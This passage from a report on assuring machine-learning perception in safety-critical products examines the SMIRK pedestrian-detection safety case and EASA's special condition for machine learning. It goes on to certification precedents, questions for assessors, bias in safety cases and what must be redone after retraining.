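SMIRK's radar first detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If the time is under four seconds, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. If it does, a guard checks whether the detected object resembles the training data, and the car brakes only if the guard accepts it. SMIRK therefore needs detections from both sensors, unlike the invented car, which brakes when either one detects someone.

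The hazard analysis found two dangers, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something else. The guard is there because ghost braking can also kill and the driver has no chance to counteract it, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed.

The operating domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The team ran each of the simulator's eight human figures through 616 scenarios, varying the figure's speed, direction and distance. Three figures went into the development data, two into an internal test set and three into the final verification set, so the network never trained on the figures in its final test. Engineers from a different company, Infotiv, led the verification.

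The table gives the results on the verification set, which has 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

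The last row does not support Borg and colleagues' conclusion that the network with its guard meets every requirement. The written requirement is that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, but the results apply a limit of 3%. With the guard, 2.3% of sequences fail, so the system meets the 3% limit but not the written requirement. The discrepancy may be a slip in either the requirement or the results, but an assessor would have to ask which limit the hazard analysis supports.

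The guard also does more harm than the totals suggest. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar object. Within 80 metres, the guard cut false detections from 330 to 23 and rejected all the cubes and pyramids in the test, but it raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The results by slice (a part of the test data with something in common) show which pedestrians were missed.

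| Slice of the verification set | Figure it contains | Missed by network alone, all distances | Missed with guard, all distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | One construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Female | One businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Children | One boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome slice, and show that the requirements still hold for them because nearly all the misses are more than 80 metres away, outside the required range. The construction worker is the bigger problem because almost all the images of him that the guard rejected were within 50 metres. The three figures follow the same scenarios, so each appears in about 29,000 images at that range, and the system misses the worker in about 9% of the images of him. That is above the 7% limit, which the system meets only on average. The network is also separately required to identify pedestrians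 whatever their appearance.

The guard probably rejects the worker because nobody dressed like him was in the development data. But each slice contains only one human figure, so the results can't separate the effect of sex from that of clothing. They are also weak evidence of fairness, because all 69,000 images in the female slice show the same woman.

Once the guard has rejected an object in an image, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter and leaves the braking to the driver. The published image counts are not enough to tell whether the worker's rejected images come from a few dozen of his 616 scenarios or from nearly all of them.

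The team also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations of position, speed, angle and appearance to cover every pair of values. SMIRK started braking in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car hit them at almost full speed. This still counted as a pass, because the requirement is to start braking. Four scenarios used a figure from the development data. Another four used the construction worker, and the team repeated each of these once with small random changes. Even if those eight runs with the construction worker were independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails to brake for him at most 31% of the time.

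Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They forbid anyone to use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they have not worked out how far the safety case would apply to one. The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so the network has been exposed to very few things other than pedestrians. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature. The guard is unreliable for objects closer than 10 metres, so the team switched it off at that range. The case does not cover deliberate attacks. Because the industrial partners feared liability, the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, which it accepts threatens the work's validity.

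The case is still valuable because outsiders can recount its results. It also shows how much work a case takes, since even this minimal operating domain needed 34 documents.

### EASA's special condition

A special condition is a requirement that an aviation authority adds when its existing rules do not cover a new feature. EASA issued one for machine learning, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (SC-AI-01), in April 2022, after applicants proposed to build trained neural networks into their systems. EASA attached it to two paragraphs of the rules for small aeroplanes because it found that these did not adequately cover explainability or the ethics-based assessment.

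The applicant must show compliance with each applicable objective in Chapter C of EASA's first concept paper on machine learning, and must plan the system's development accordingly. Another chapter indicates how many objectives apply, depending on the type of system and how critical it is.

The special condition refers only to the paper on Level 1 systems, which assist a person, so it does not cover human-AI teaming or advanced automation. That paper covers models that learn from data, not symbolic AI. EASA attached no means of compliance, so the applicant has to propose its own. The special condition also sets no error rate, test size or limit on differences between groups, so the applicant has to derive these from its safety analysis and agree them with EASA.

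EASA did not hold a public consultation on the special condition, because it had already consulted on the technical content for ten weeks in 2021. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) later consulted on adopting the condition, together with others that EASA had published since Britain left the European system. According to the CAA's *Adoption of new Special Conditions in relation to Airworthiness of Part 21*, all five respondents agreed, none commented on the technical content, and the CAA will adopt the conditions. Five responses are little scrutiny for a document with such wide consequences. A British applicant should check which version of the concept paper applies, because EASA has since revised it.

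### What authorities have approved

EASA says it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. The best-known candidate is PilotEye, a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that detects other aircraft and alerts the pilot. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported in June that the FAA and EASA were jointly assessing PilotEye and a helicopter version at level C, and had finished two of four audits. The remaining audits would normally cover the hardest part, the verification results. In October 2025, AOPA, an American pilots' association, still described PilotEye as undergoing certification. An applicant that wants to cite it as a precedent should first check that it has been certified.

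The FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on its level D altitude network covers only the means of compliance, which Collins can use under several of the agency's equipment standards. Equipment containing the network still needs its own approval. Demonstrations are even weaker precedents. AVweb reported that EASA chose ten AI systems from 50 entries, including one that helps crews compare options, for a competition in September 2026 in which conference visitors voted for the winners.

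Medicine has far more authorised AI systems than other safety-critical fields. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them by comparison with a device already on the market. IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image, has stronger evidence. The FDA authorised it in 2018 as a medium-risk device. Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. It detected 87.2% of cases, above the 85% target set in advance, and gave the right result for 90.7% of people without the disease. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not prove that the true rate is above 85%.

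Cars with learned pedestrian detection are common, but approval seldom involves the network itself. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars. In Europe, an authority approves the vehicle type, and UN Regulation 152 requires track tests of automatic emergency braking with dummies. Testers run each scenario twice and may repeat it once if a run fails. Two successful runs show with 95% confidence only that the system fails at most 78% of the time in that scenario. Any further confidence has to come from the manufacturer's own development evidence, which it rarely publishes. Germany's 2021 approval of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under UN Regulation 157 also covered a complete system, which can drive in slow motorway traffic.

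Rail has fewer precedents. Driverless metros have run for decades, but they rely on protected tracks and conventional signalling. Learned perception for trains on open track has mostly been limited to research projects, such as Germany's safe.trAIn.

### Questions for the assessor

An assessor can't repeat all the applicant's work, so the order of the questions matters, because a fault found early can make the later evidence irrelevant.

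1. Which exact version does the applicant want approved? The assessor should ask for a digital fingerprint of the installed network and look for the same one in every test report.
2. Does the top claim cover the hazard, in all the conditions in which people can use the product?
3. If every sub-claim were true, would the top claim follow? Bloomfield and Rushby note that many of the worst recent failures came from components that worked as specified but interacted in ways nobody had expected. SMIRK's guard does its own job well and makes the system miss more people.
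4. Is each piece of evidence a proof, a statistical estimate, a measurement or material for review, and is that enough for its sub-claim?
5. Did the applicant fix the limits, groups and test plan before it saw the results?
6. Which results depend on the same data, labels, tool or people?
7. Can someone else reproduce the result that matters most? Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the step to the claim. A fragile claim may still be true.
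8. Which doubts did the applicant record, and what closed each of them?
9. What would make the applicant reopen the case after approval?

For the seventh question, the assessor could choose 50 encounters at random and watch the applicant run them on the installed network. This will often expose a wrong version, a missing file or a script that drops failures, but it can't confirm a low miss rate.

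The table lists some common faults.

| Fault | Sign | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence comes from an older version of the model | The test report predates the last training run | Matching fingerprints |
| Two tests that share one dataset count as independent | Both reports give the same number of images or the same collection dates | A list of the data behind each result |
| A proof concerns a property that nobody needs | No hazard leads to the property, or the proved change is smaller than the camera's ordinary noise | The hazard that the proof addresses |
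| A fairness result has no group sizes | Percentages without counts | People tested and people missed in each group |
| The limit has moved | The requirement and the results give different figures | The dated requirement |
| A monitor gets credit only for the errors it catches | Nothing on correct outputs that it rejected | Both counts, for each group |

Shared data can be hard to spot. Suppose the maker of a pedestrian detector reports a miss rate and a robustness result, both from the same 1,000 images, and the labellers overlooked 30 distant pedestrians. Neither result counts those 30 people, so their agreement is not evidence that the labels are right. A second test needs new images and preferably different labellers.

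### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The applicant writes the safety case, pays for the evidence and wants approval. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted them to look for ways it could be unsafe instead.

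The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. They missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

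SMIRK may be a milder example. Borg and colleagues describe the guard as their project's main contribution, and they discuss the false detections it removes much more than the additional pedestrians it causes the system to miss. There is no sign of bad faith, since they published the figures that reveal the problem.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that every approval rests on an argument, whether or not anyone writes it down. An authority that approves a product because it meets a standard assumes that the standard is enough for that product. A written case at least lets critics challenge the argument. Lee and colleagues add that explicit claims and baselines help different reviewers judge risks consistently. Assurance 2.0 answers Leveson more directly by making the search for doubts part of the method.

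A register of doubts is useful only if someone other than the author of the safety case looks for them. Otherwise, an applicant can fill it with doubts that it already knows how to dismiss. A separate team rewarded for finding faults is a better safeguard, and so is an assessor who chooses some of the tests. Asking which recorded doubts led the applicant to change the design also helps. If none did during two years of work on a new kind of component, the applicant probably did not search thoroughly.

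### What to redo after retraining

Retraining changes the weights throughout a network, so even a small addition to the training data can alter its outputs on images unrelated to the addition. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that under EASA's guidance a change to the hardware or software running the network also requires an impact analysis, and that the earlier certification doesn't automatically carry over. The table suggests what the maker of a pedestrian detector would have to do.

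| Evidence | After retraining | After a new chip or compiler | After widening the operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and requirements | Check that they still apply | Check timing and hardware faults | Redo |
| Data coverage | Redo if the data changed | Keep | Redo |
| Miss rates, overall and by group | Redo on fresh data | Rerun on the new device | Add tests of the new conditions |
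| Proofs about the network | Redo | Show that they still hold on the device | Add proofs for the new conditions |
| Monitor settings and error counts | Redo | Rerun | Redo |
| Joint misses by camera and radar | Redo | Rerun | Add tests of the new conditions |

A new version that misses fewer people overall may still miss some whom the old version detected. Suppose the maker runs both versions on the same 5,000 new encounters, and the old one misses 60 people and the new one 50. If both miss the same 15, the new version detects 45 people whom the old one missed but misses 35 whom the old one detected. A split of 45 to 35 could easily be chance, so the test doesn't establish an improvement. The maker should also look at those 35 people, because they may have something in common.

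An improvement can even invalidate the assurance case. Suppose retraining halves the camera network's misses from 2% to 1%, but the radar already detected all the additional people the camera now detects. The radar then misses 10% of the people the camera misses, up from 5%. This makes the second sub-claim false, although the brake still fails in 0.1% of encounters. The maker could avoid this by making a single claim about joint misses and testing it directly.

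The simplest policy is to change the network rarely. Britain's Military Aviation Authority, in a notice (MAA 2025), recommends that early learned models in aircraft stay fixed and work within a defined operating domain. But a fixed network keeps its known faults, and an applicant may delay correcting them to avoid seeking a new approval.

In the US, the FDA lets medical device manufacturers avoid this by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the original application. In the plan, the manufacturer states which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it will accept. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For the invented detector, such a plan might allow retraining on new images from the same camera if the new version passes a fresh test in every group and the number of people that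 both the detector and the radar miss does not rise. A new camera or a wider operating domain would fall outside the plan.

Any plan requires the applicant to control the model. Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers of large AI models may update them without notice, so that the system in use is no longer the one the assurance case covers. An applicant that buys a model therefore needs a contract that fixes the version and a start-up check that the model's fingerprint still matches that version.
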